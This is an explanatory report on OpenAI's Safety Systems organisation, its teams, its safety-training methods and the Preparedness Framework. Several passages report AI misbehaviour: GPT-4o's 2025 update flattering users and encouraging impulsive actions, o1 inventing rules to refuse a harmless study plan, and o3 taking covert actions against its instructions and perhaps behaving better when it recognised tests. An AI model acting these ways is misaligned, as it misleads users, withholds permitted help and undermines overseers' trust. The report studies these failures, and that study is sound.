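# OpenAI's Safety Systems organisation: structure, methods and leadership, 2023 to 2026

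## What Safety Systems does and how it is organised

Safety Systems is the OpenAI organisation responsible for the safety of models the company has released or is about to release. Its staff decide how a model should respond to risky requests, train models to respond that way, test for dangerous abilities and build safeguards. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk from a model, such as a refusal learned in training, a filter, an account ban or a limit on access. *Program Manager, Safety*, an undated OpenAI job advertisement, also lists "deployment decisions" among the organisation's tasks, so its work extends beyond research to whether a model is launched.

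Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs improve on some measure. Reinforcement learning is training in which the model produces outputs, receives a score for each, and shifts towards outputs that score higher. Deployment means making a model available to the public or only to OpenAI's staff. An evaluation tests what a model can do or how it behaves, usually with a set of tasks and a scoring rule. A system card is the safety report that OpenAI publishes with a model.

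Several other departments at OpenAI also work on safety, and the company's job listings give the best view of how the work is divided. In October 2026 OpenAI listed 818 openings, at least a dozen of them under Safety Systems. Alignment was a separate department. Alignment research is the study of how to make models pursue what people intend, and its long-term form concerns systems far more capable than any that exist. Security, another department, protects the company's own networks, data and model weights. Global Affairs and Product Policy were hiring for work on technical standards and regulation, which is policy in the sense of dealing with governments, whereas "model policy" means rules for what a model should do. Trust & Safety and Intelligence & Investigations, also separate, were recruiting people to respond to harmful use of the products.

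These boundaries are not clear-cut. OpenAI was recruiting one interpretability researcher (someone who studies a model's internal workings) for Safety Systems and another for Alignment, and it had listed the job of "Safety Transparency Editor, Safety Systems" under Marketing.

### Origins and the split of 2023

Dave Willner, OpenAI's head of trust and safety, stepped down in July 2023, citing the strain the job put on his family life. Trust and safety teams try to limit hate speech, misinformation and other harmful content on a company's platform. Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, managed the team directly in the interim, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's head of trust and safety steps down* (2023).

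After launching GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI asked Lilian Weng, one of its researchers, to build a dedicated safety systems team. That October, OpenAI (2023) described three groups in an update for the UK AI Safety Summit. Safety Systems did research and built "systematic solutions" for deploying the company's best models safely. Superalignment, led by co-founder Ilya Sutskever and head of alignment Jan Leike, worked on controlling AI much smarter than people. It had a four-year goal and a promise of 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by June 2023. Preparedness, the newest group, was to track catastrophic risks from the most capable ("frontier") models: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; mass persuasion; and models that copy themselves and acquire resources.

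In a talk, *Preparedness @ OpenAI*, Aleksander Mądry, the MIT professor who first led Preparedness, described how OpenAI divided safety work among three teams. He said Safety Systems was concerned with bad people exploiting OpenAI's own systems, and Superalignment with bad AIs harming people. Preparedness covered the remaining danger, "bad people doing bad things with AI", and asked how it would change over time.

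Press summaries from the end of 2023 described Safety Systems more narrowly. OODA Loop gave racist bias as an example of its concerns, and *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol* assigned it the risks that remain after a model is released, such as privacy breaches and false information. In an October document, OpenAI had described its existing safety work, including that of Safety Systems, as covering both pre-deployment and post-deployment risks. OpenAI's description fits the later evidence better, since most of the teams described in its job advertisements work before launch. The three groups also depended on one another from the start. Under the December 2023 version of its framework for catastrophic risk, OpenAI expected Preparedness to call on Safety Systems, Security, Superalignment and Policy Research for help.

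The three-way split lasted about half a year, until OpenAI disbanded Superalignment in May 2024. In July, chief executive Sam Altman moved Mądry to a research project and put Weng and another executive, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, in charge of Preparedness. Altman wrote in a post, quoted in NDTV's *OpenAI Assigns New Project To AI Safety Leader Madry In Revamp* (2024), that they were taking over "as part of unifying our safety work". When Weng announced her departure that November, she said Safety Systems had more than 80 scientists, researchers and policy experts.

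In April 2025 an OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete, a newsletter on AI and capitalism, that several teams now shared the preparedness work. That December the company was again advertising for a head of the programme, a post within Safety Systems (OpenAI, *Head of Preparedness*, 2025). Since July 2026 the safety teams have reported to Mia Glaese, vice-president of research and safety, with Saachi Jain as interim head of Safety Systems, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again. Its head of safety is leaving*.

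No later headcount for Safety Systems alone is public. Zico Kolter, who chairs the board's Safety and Security Committee, testified in 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that about 200 people at OpenAI work on safety. That total, reported in The Verge's *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* (2026), also includes alignment researchers and investigators, so comparing it with Weng's 80 would not show how much Safety Systems has grown. Kolter also named Preparedness and model policy alongside Safety Systems, as if they were separate from it, whereas OpenAI's advertisements place both inside it.

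### The teams

OpenAI publishes no full organisation chart, and the former Safety Systems web address now leads to *Research and releases*, a general list of papers and announcements. The remaining source is recruitment material, which is good evidence that a team existed and of what its managers wanted from it, but much weaker evidence of what it achieved.

**Model Policy** writes policies and taxonomies, which are structured classifications of risky requests. It uses expert knowledge, for instance of biosecurity or mental health, and data on how models respond. One OpenAI job advertisement, *Model Policy Manager*, is for a specialist in chemical and biological risk, who must decide where legitimate scientific inquiry ends and information that could enable misuse begins. The taxonomies are used in training data, evaluations and safety monitoring, so a badly drawn category would affect all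 three. According to Kolter, the team also develops the Model Spec, OpenAI's public statement of how its models should behave. In an older copy of the *Model Policy Manager* advertisement, the team is called Human-AI Interaction.

**Robustness and safety training** trains models to follow such policies. Its researchers use the written rules and known ways of attacking a model to develop training methods for OpenAI's main models and products. OpenAI's *Researcher, Robustness & Safety Training* describes the difficulty as enforcing "nuanced safety policies without trading off helpfulness and capabilities". By April 2024 OpenAI was using almost the same wording for a team called Model Safety Research, so Robustness and safety training is probably a new name for the same work.

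**Safety Research** overlaps heavily with it. The two job advertisements share several duties word for word, but OpenAI's *Technical Lead, Safety Research* role involves longer-term research. The technical lead is to develop evaluations that detect misalignment or "inner goals" in a model, and ways for people to supervise long-running tasks. The work is for other researchers, Trust & Safety, policy staff and the alignment teams. In 2023 such work would have belonged to Superalignment, which suggests that Safety Systems and its neighbouring teams are no longer divided by whether they work on present or future risks.

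**Pretraining Safety** works on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, which comes before the later stages (post-training) that turn a model into an assistant. The team examines early versions of a model for unsafe behaviour and changes the data or the training set-up so that later safety training has less to correct. Its partners include the Training department, according to OpenAI's *Researcher, Pretraining Safety*.

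**Safety Oversight** develops AI systems that monitor other models for misuse and misalignment, and works with Trust & Safety, legal and policy staff to apply them, according to OpenAI's *Researcher, Safety Oversight*.

**Agent Safety** works on agents, models that act over many steps, for example by writing and running code. One group is to "mine incidents", according to OpenAI's *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations*, and turn them into tests and training exercises that prevent a repeat. A second group works with the engineers of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build limits around the agent, such as permissions and isolated environments. OpenAI's *Researcher, Agent Safety, Oversight and System Mitigations* requires the researcher to reduce both the number of harmful actions that get through and the drawbacks of these limits: unnecessary blocks, delays, and the burden on users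 who have to approve each step.

**Safety Engineering** builds internal software around the workflows of researchers and policy writers, who use it to label data, inspect failures and decide what to fix. OpenAI's *Software Engineer, Safety Engineering* describes work that concentrates on mental health and other protections for vulnerable users, with the stated aim of shortening the time between finding a safety problem and fixing it. Other engineers in the organisation run the public-facing systems for content moderation and abuse detection, and make repairs during live incidents, according to OpenAI's *Software Engineer, AI Safety*.

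**Preparedness** assesses which models could contribute to catastrophe. It combines forecasts of what models will be able to do with threat models, which are detailed accounts of how someone, or a model acting on its own, could cause severe harm. The team uses these to develop evaluations and set targets for safeguards. The biological and cyber risk specialists who design those safeguards are among those who use this work, according to OpenAI's *Threat Modeler, Preparedness*. The team also checks safeguards in use. OpenAI's *Data Scientist, Preparedness* describes a job that involves counting both the harm that filters miss and the legitimate requests they block. The team's scope has widened since Mądry's talk. OpenAI's job advertisement *Researcher, Recursive Self-Improvement Safety* concerns AI that speeds up its own development and the danger of people losing control of it, which was Superalignment's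 subject in 2023.

**Programme managers** coordinate the launch process. Research, product, engineering, legal and policy staff report risks to them and propose remedies. The managers record these in risk tables, along with monitoring plans and pending decisions. The people responsible for the launch use the tables to see what remains unresolved.

The evidence for these teams varies in age, and some rest on a single page.

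| Team | When it appears in OpenAI's recruitment |
|---|---|
| Model Policy | Inside Safety Systems in a 2026 advertisement; its own department in the October 2026 jobs list |
| Robustness and safety training | October 2026; probably 2024 under another name |
| Safety Research | One undated advertisement |
| Pretraining Safety | One undated advertisement; absent from the October 2026 list |
| Safety Oversight | October 2026 |
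| Agent Safety | October 2026 only |
| Safety Engineering | One undated advertisement |
| Preparedness | Inside Safety Systems in December 2025 and October 2026 |
| Launch programme managers | One undated advertisement; absent from the October 2026 list |

A team missing from a jobs list may only have had no vacancy. OpenAI's *Model Policy*, the 2026 advertisement, places the Model Policy team "within Safety Systems", so the team's separate heading in October could reflect the summer's reorganisation or just the way the recruitment software sorts jobs. Teams do appear and disappear, though. By September 2024 OpenAI was hiring for a Safety Reasoning Research team, whose concerns included election misinformation, but that name does not appear in the later advertisements.

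### A model's path to release

Most of these teams work on a new model in a rough order. Policy writers first decide how it should behave in sensitive areas, and safety researchers then train it to behave that way. Both groups repeat their work because tests on early versions reveal gaps in the rules and the training.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, issued in May 2026 to meet Californian and European law, commits the company to a set of risk evaluations before deployment. These are repeatable tests that take few resources to run and serve as proxies for the real danger. The company treats them as better at ruling out a dangerous capability than at proving that one is present. To check the results, it can add red teaming, in which experts try to draw harmful behaviour out of the model, and tests by outside organisations.

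GPT-4 is an early example of test results changing a model. Before its release in 2023, OpenAI hired cybersecurity experts to test how criminals could use it. They found that GPT-4 could explain some software vulnerabilities but was poor at building working exploits. It was better at deception, and could draft realistic messages to trick a target if given background knowledge about them. OpenAI responded by training the model to refuse malicious cybersecurity requests and by expanding its systems for detecting misuse.

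The launch review runs alongside this work. Programme managers track each risk from early scoping until after the launch, and findings on severe risks go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that recommends safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, company leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decisions. If the risk left after safeguards is still too high, OpenAI promises not to deploy the model until further measures reduce it. The governance framework applies this process to public releases but to only some internal uses, mainly those where a model might get around human oversight.

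OpenAI usually publishes a system card when it releases a model. It had published two, for GPT-4 and the image generator DALL-E 2, before it promised the White House regular safety reporting in July 2023. There have been exceptions since then. For example, Obsolete noted that OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a card in April 2025, saying it was not a frontier model.

After release, the work turns to enforcement. OpenAI looks for abuse, investigates reports from users and staff, and acts on what it finds. Serious cases fall under an incident response plan, which requires staff to judge severity, contain the harm, find the root cause and report to the authorities where the law demands it. The programme managers are responsible for applying the lessons to the next launch. When an agent fails, the Agent Safety team uses the incident more directly, turning it into a training exercise for the next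 model.

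## How rules for model behaviour are written and trained in

OpenAI staff write rules for model behaviour in the public Model Spec and in more detailed internal policies on subjects such as self-harm and crime. Researchers turn the rules into training examples or into a score for reinforcement learning, then test whether the trained model follows them. Models can still break clear rules, as one that OpenAI released in April 2025 did.

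### Writing the rules

OpenAI published the first Model Spec in 2024. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the spec's core as a "chain of command", which ranks instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. Neither developers nor users can override the hard rules, such as the one against helping to make a bomb. Defaults apply until someone asks for something else. One default discourages abusive language, but a user who asks for a comic insult should generally get it. Sample replies show where the difficult boundaries are. For example, if a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, the model should write one without first lecturing the user on ethics.

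Zico Kolter credited the Model Policy team with developing the Spec, but OpenAI says many departments share the work. Any employee can propose a change, dozens have written parts of the text, and people from several departments approve the final version. Much of the writing restates existing internal policies in simpler language. The writers aim to keep the Spec up to three months ahead of how the models actually behave, so some gap between the two is deliberate. The revision of 18 August 2026 clarified how models should relate to teenagers and handle false premises, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*.

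An internal policy on model behaviour has to be exact. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) gives a simplified example in which a content policy sorts requests into categories and a behaviour policy assigns a type of reply to each category. A "hard refusal" is a short apology and a statement that the model cannot help. A "soft refusal", used when someone asks about methods of self-harm, also acknowledges the person's emotional state. The model should answer requests that only mention harmful material, such as a question about whether a passage counts as hate speech.

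### Rule-based rewards

Developers commonly train a model to follow a policy by paying people to rank its replies, then training a second model, the reward model, to predict the rankings. Mu and colleagues wanted to do this with far less human labelling. All ten researchers listed OpenAI as their affiliation, without naming a team. They included Lilian Weng, who then led Safety Systems; Johannes Heidecke, who succeeded her; and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder.

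Human rankings of model replies went out of date whenever OpenAI changed its policy, and annotators filled gaps in their instructions with their own assumptions. Some, for example, favoured replies to suicidal users that gave a US hotline number, which is useless in other countries.

The researchers therefore split the policy into simple propositions about a reply, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticises the user". A language model acting as grader estimates the probability that each proposition is true. The total reward is

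R = R_helpful + Σ wᵢφᵢ

where R_helpful is the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness, φᵢ is mostly the grader's probability for one proposition, and wᵢ is the weight of that proposition. A few of the φᵢ combine several propositions into a class such as "ideal reply".

To set the weights, the researchers had a model write four replies of different quality to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a request that called for refusal, these could be one perfect refusal, two clumsy ones and one reply with the forbidden content. They then chose weights that ranked better replies above worse ones. Each pair of replies adds a penalty of max(0, 1 + R_worse − R_better), which is zero when the better reply scores at least one point higher. With about twenty weights to fit, this takes minutes on a laptop. People labelled only 518 replies, which the researchers used to refine the grader's instructions.

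In the final comparison, members of the research team judged replies without knowing which model had written them.

| Training | Replies without unsafe content | Harmless requests answered | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety rankings | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two percentages, so it treats a harmful reply and a needless refusal as equally bad. The model trained with rule-based rewards scored higher on F1, but the model trained on human rankings did better on safety alone. A company that considered one harmful answer worse than several needless refusals could reasonably prefer the second model. The test was also small, with only 70 prompts that called for a hard refusal. Rule-based rewards depend on a capable grader. The largest grader judged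 propositions correctly 94% of the time, and the smallest 44%.

### Deliberative alignment

A model trained with rule-based rewards never sees the policy, and has to infer it from the scores. Melody Guan and 14 colleagues taught the text directly to OpenAI's o-series. These are reasoning models, which write out a "chain of thought" before answering. The work seems to have drawn on more of the company than the earlier method. Besides Heidecke and Saachi Jain of Safety Systems, the authors included Jason Wei and Hyung Won Chung, who are known for their work on reasoning models. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes the following stages:

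1. Researchers train a reasoning model to be helpful, using no safety data.
2. They give a model prompts on sensitive subjects, each with the relevant policy text placed in the system prompt (the instructions that come before a user's message). The model produces chains of thought that refer to the policy, followed by answers.
3. A reward model with access to the policy scores these examples, and the researchers filter out the poor ones.
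4. They remove the policy from the prompts and fine-tune the model on what remains. Fine-tuning is further training on chosen examples, and here it teaches the model to recall the policy and reason about it unaided.
5. In reinforcement learning, the same reward model scores new answers.

No one has to write or label the answers by hand. In one sample, a user asked for payment methods that police could not trace, for use on a pornographic website. The user encoded the request with a simple letter substitution and told the model, o1, not to print the decoded text. In its chain of thought, o1 decoded the message, identified the trick, compared the request with the policy on wrongdoing and concluded that it should refuse.

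In the o1 system card, OpenAI (2024) reported that the share of replies without unsafe content on a difficult set of harmful requests rose from 71.3% for GPT-4o to 92% for o1. On XSTest, a public test made up of harmless questions that look dangerous, such as how to "kill" a Python process, the share of questions answered rose from 92.4% to 94%. On requests that combined text and images, o1 refused far fewer harmless ones, but its safety score fell from 99% to 96%. GPT-4o and o1 differ in much more than safety training, so these figures do not isolate the effect of the method.

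Reasoning about rules also allowed a new kind of mistake, in which the model invented a policy and withheld information because of it. OpenAI found 91 such cases when it searched about 100,000 chains of thought for signs of deception. In one example, o1 refused to write a study plan for a university application because it wrongly concluded that this would be forbidden help with cheating.

OpenAI later used the method to reduce models' covert actions against their instructions. After o3 was trained on a policy against scheming, its rate of such actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. OpenAI warned that rare serious failures remained and that models might have behaved better because they recognised the tests.

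### Safe-completions

Both methods had mainly taught models when to refuse, so the models' responses depended too much on how a request was worded. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, asked o3 for the electrical details needed to ignite a firework material from a distance. The model answered fully when the question was phrased like an engineering exercise but refused when it was phrased more bluntly, although both versions requested the same information. Such requests are "dual-use", meaning they could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose.

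All seven authors gave OpenAI as their affiliation, and Jain was named last. Three of them, Alec Helyar, Alex Beutel and Andrea Vallone, had also worked on both earlier papers. Vallone led model policy before leaving the company.

The team first changed the policy. Under the old version, models had to refuse anything that looked like a request for advice on wrongdoing. The new test is whether the reply would make harm materially easier. For example, a model may describe in general terms how car thieves work but may not give a usable procedure. If a user explicitly states an intent to cause harm, such as a plan to blow up a building, the model should still refuse to give even general information.

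Training followed deliberative alignment up to the reinforcement stage, except that the examples showed three kinds of reply: a full answer, a partial answer within safe limits, and a refusal that explains itself and suggests alternatives. The new reward is

r = h × s

where h is helpfulness and s is safety, each between 0 and 1. A reply can earn a high h by doing what the user asked or by offering a useful alternative. Clear or severe violations of the policy bring s down to 0, and borderline ones reduce it by less.

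Suppose a user asks how burglars get past an ordinary front-door lock. The user may be a burglar or a resident choosing a new lock. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| Reply | Helpfulness (h) | Safety (s) | Reward (h × s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Full instructions, with tools and technique | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Common weaknesses in general terms, with advice on better locks | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.63 |

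The partial answer scores much higher, and the model does not have to infer who is asking. Multiplying the helpfulness and safety scores also prevents helpfulness from making up for danger. If the scores were added, a perfectly helpful but wholly unsafe reply would earn 1, as would a safe but useless one, whereas both earn 0 when the scores are multiplied.

Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a model that differed only in safety training, using about 9,000 prompts drawn from ChatGPT traffic. Safe-completions improved safety on dual-use requests. Safety on benign and malicious requests stayed about the same overall, but fell slightly on malicious requests about crime. Average helpfulness on malicious requests rose by more than one point on a four-point scale. Part of that rise comes from the scale itself, on which a bare refusal scores lowest by definition and the explanations and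 alternatives that the new method teaches score higher.

Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy provide better evidence. They rated 90% of the new version's replies safe, compared with 87% for the version trained to refuse. They also found the new version's reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. GPT-5 Thinking, which OpenAI trained with safe-completions, beat o3 by similar margins, but the two models differ in many other ways. Its unsafe replies were also usually less harmful than o3's. On biology prompts, graders rated 14.7% of its unsafe replies as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

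Researchers elsewhere have taken up the idea, though not always in full. *ALTSTEER* (2026) proposes making refusals more constructive without changing which requests a model refuses.

### What OpenAI reports about its 2026 models

OpenAI still uses the term "safe completion" in its safety reports. The main measure in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) is the "safe completion rate", the share of difficult conversations in which neither the model's words nor its actions break policy. GPT-6 Astra matched or beat its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on all these tests. Because a bare refusal also counts as safe, OpenAI measured needless refusals separately and found that GPT-6 Astra made fewer of them.

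OpenAI now tests what agents do as well as what they write. It has also trained models to apply stricter limits for users under 18 and to be more cautious with users whom its systems flag as high-risk. In the system card for its voice model GPT-Live-1, OpenAI reported that the model scored 0.98 on difficult spoken prompts about self-harm, compared with 0.72 for the older voice mode. These results are for whole models, so they cannot show how much any one training method contributed.

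In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, a post on OpenAI's alignment research blog, OpenAI researchers Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested how well models follow the Model Spec, using 596 prompts that cover every section applicable to text. GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases, o3 in 80%, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. The prompts are mostly simple everyday ones, with no attempts to trick the model. The older models are at a disadvantage because the rules have changed since they were trained. GPT-5 Thinking also graded the responses, so it may have favoured its own interpretation of the rules when it gave itself the highest score.

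### The sycophantic update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic, or excessively agreeable. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions, even though the Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes a ChatGPT update's sycophancy mainly to the reward used in training. OpenAI trains ChatGPT on a weighted mixture of reward signals, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings can favour agreeable answers because people sometimes prefer to hear that they are right. OpenAI believes that the new signal, combined with other changes that had each looked beneficial alone, weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

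The update did well in OpenAI's pre-launch tests, which covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Users also seemed to like it in A/B tests, which give a small group the new version and compare their reactions with those of other users. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, and no launch test measured sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers studying emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

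Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, although they were more concerned about tone and did not mention sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and the positive metrics, and it launched the update because users in the trial had responded well. It later called this decision "the wrong call".

By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. It then promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat faults such as deception or an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' judgement. It also planned optional early trials and said it would announce small updates as well as large ones. The promise to act on testers' judgement addresses the failure most directly, but it is the hardest for outsiders to check,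 because the public may never learn of a launch that OpenAI blocks.

### Conversations about mental health

The episode also made OpenAI recognise how many people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. In October 2025 it reported on three kinds of conversation: those with signs of psychosis or mania, those about suicide or self-harm, and those suggesting a user relied on the chatbot at the expense of relationships or obligations. For each, staff wrote a taxonomy describing the warning signs and the replies they wanted, had outside experts review it, and then used it in training and measurement.

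According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners contributed to the work. Some wrote ideal answers or advised on the approach, and others rated the models' replies. The raters compared the updated GPT-5 with GPT-4o, while OpenAI's automated tests compared it with the August 2025 version of GPT-5.

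| Subject | Weekly users showing possible signs | Fewer undesired replies, by clinicians' ratings | Compliance in OpenAI's automated test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 39% | 27% before, 92% after |
| Suicide or self-harm | 0.15% | 52% | 77% before, 91% after |
| Emotional reliance | 0.15% | 42% | 50% before, 97% after |

ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and more than 900 million by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). At that scale, 0.15% of users is between 750,000 and 1.35 million people a week. The estimates are rough because even an accurate detector of something so rare produces many false alarms.

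OpenAI also estimated that replies falling short of its rules had become 65% to 80% less common in real use. That estimate and the automated scores measure compliance with OpenAI's own taxonomies, so they would miss any harm the taxonomies leave out. The clinicians' ratings are a partial check, and they show a clear but smaller improvement. However, the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable, so a compliance score of 92% does not mean that any given psychiatrist would be satisfied with 92% of replies. The test conversations were deliberately difficult, so the scores do not measure how often ordinary users receive bad replies.

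The work led OpenAI to add tests for mental health and emotional reliance to its standard safety review before deployment. These tests were in place by November 2025, when it released GPT-5.1. In 2026, OpenAI worked on recognising danger that emerges only over the course of a conversation, focusing at first only on self-harm and harm to others.

Florida sued OpenAI over such conversations in June 2026, and eight other state attorneys general followed on 14 October, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They say the chatbot encouraged delusions and either helped with suicide or failed to discourage it. More than a dozen private suits also allege harm. OpenAI replies that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work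 with the states on industry-wide policies. Its October 2025 figures give each side some support, showing a substantial improvement but also that the version of GPT-5 in use that August met OpenAI's own standard in only 27% of the difficult test conversations about psychosis, mania and similar symptoms.

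## How Preparedness assesses severe risks before release

If Preparedness tests show that a new model has crossed a danger threshold, OpenAI must put suitable safeguards in place before releasing it. The Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a designee decides. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision, which the board can reverse. These rules are in the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI first published in December 2023 and rewrote in April 2025.

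### The procedure

The 2025 framework covers only "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks an ability if testers can measure it and it could plausibly cause such harm. The harm must also be new, meaning people could not have caused it with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

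Three categories meet these criteria. Each has a High threshold, for models that make an existing danger significantly worse, and a Critical threshold, for models that create an unprecedented danger.

| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to create a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole process without people |
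| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important software flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without people, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack given only a broad goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as a strong mid-career engineer assigned to every OpenAI researcher | Fully automates AI research, for example by making a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

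OpenAI also studies five "research categories" that do not yet meet the criteria. They are long-range autonomy, sandbagging (when a model performs differently in tests than in real use), self-replication, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological weapons.

OpenAI runs automated tests on each model the framework covers, and sets in advance the scores that suggest a model may have crossed a threshold. Testers try to elicit the model's full abilities by using its strongest settings and a version that almost never refuses. OpenAI treats the results as a lower bound on those abilities, because users may later find better ways to draw them out. The Safety Advisory Group receives the results in a Capabilities Report. It can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or testing by outside experts.

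When a model crosses a capability threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report describing how severe harm could happen, which measures would prevent it, how well they work and how much risk remains. OpenAI considers malicious users separately from a misaligned model, which causes harm on its own. For malicious users, staff can argue that the model refuses dangerous requests, that OpenAI would catch abusers in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. For a misaligned model, they can argue that it lacks the ability to act alone, that it reliably follows human values or instructions, or that people and technical limits would stop it.

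The group then recommends deployment, asks for more evidence or proposes further safeguards. It is supposed to keep its demands "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". The group only advises, and company leadership can decide without waiting for it. Leadership also appoints the group's members and chair for a year at a time. The board committee can demand reports and review decisions, but the framework does not require its approval before a launch.

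### What changed between 2023 and 2025

The December 2023 framework had four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. OpenAI rated models low, medium, high or critical in each. It could release a model only if the rating was medium or lower once safeguards were in place, and could develop it further only if the rating was high or lower.

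In 2025 OpenAI dropped the low and medium levels, saying they had played no part in the work. Staff had previously tested safeguards by repeating the capability tests on the protected model. OpenAI now called that approach flawed, and staff were to assess each safeguard directly. Self-improvement, once part of model autonomy, became its own category. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological threats to the research list, partly because nobody can study them fully without classified information.

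OpenAI dropped persuasion from both lists. It argued that persuasion did not fit the definition of severe harm and that it would deal with the risk through the Model Spec, by banning the use of its products for political campaigning, and by investigating misuse. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing and pointed to the old Critical threshold, which described a model able to persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI's reasoning suits ordinary propaganda better than that extreme case, since a model that persuasive could plausibly cause harm on the scale the framework covers.

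OpenAI promised stronger requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" a risk when it announced the new version in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). The newsletter AI Lab Watch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, judged the new framework clearly better than the old one, especially because it covered the danger of misaligned models inside the company. However, it objected that the sections on safeguards did not say how certain OpenAI had to be that they worked, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The framework's text supports this criticism, because it lists kinds of evidence that the Safety Advisory Group should consider but sets no level of remaining risk at which the group must object.

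OpenAI was still using the 2025 thresholds when it assessed its Astra model in August and September 2026. By then the company had said that it needed a broader approach and would revise the framework to cover training as well as deployment. On 28 September it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document a model's safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It was still working on a framework for doing so.

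### The clause about rivals

The 2025 version allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. The reasoning is that once such a system is available, OpenAI's own restrictions prevent less harm. TechCrunch's *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025) linked the change to growing commercial pressure to release models quickly.

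Under conditions it set itself, OpenAI may relax its own rules in response to a rival only if it rigorously confirms what the rival has done, judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announces the change publicly. It must also remain more protective than the rival and share information to prove it. These conditions still allow OpenAI to be only slightly more protective than the least careful developer, and OpenAI itself judges whether the overall risk would grow.

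OpenAI did not rely on the clause to justify releasing Astra. It has since proposed rules that would make the clause less necessary, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an article on ai-today.org. Under the proposal, all developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing agreed limits. OpenAI argued that a company that holds back alone can fall behind its competitors.

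### The Frontier Governance Framework

The Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 sets out how OpenAI meets California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks.

The legal framework covers smaller disasters, applying to a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. It also covers a broader list of dangers: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Manipulation is close to the persuasion category that OpenAI had dropped a year earlier. OpenAI calls its approach to this risk exploratory and expects monitoring after release to work better than tests beforehand. For cyberattacks and biological threats, the top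 two of the legal framework's three risk tiers closely match High and Critical.

The document also requires OpenAI to consider every six months whether to update the safety report on its most capable models, and to publish material changes to the framework within 30 days. The board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversees these risks for EU purposes.

The heads of Safety Systems and Preparedness, the chief information security officer and the general counsel are among those who may propose changes to this framework. The legal department runs the process. Under the Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group also works with "the safety organization leader" to oversee the rules and their use. Neither document gives the head of Safety Systems a veto over a release.

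### The first High designations

In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks, as its first model with High capability in biology and chemistry. The *ChatGPT agent System Card* (2025) states that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but applied the High safeguards as a precaution.

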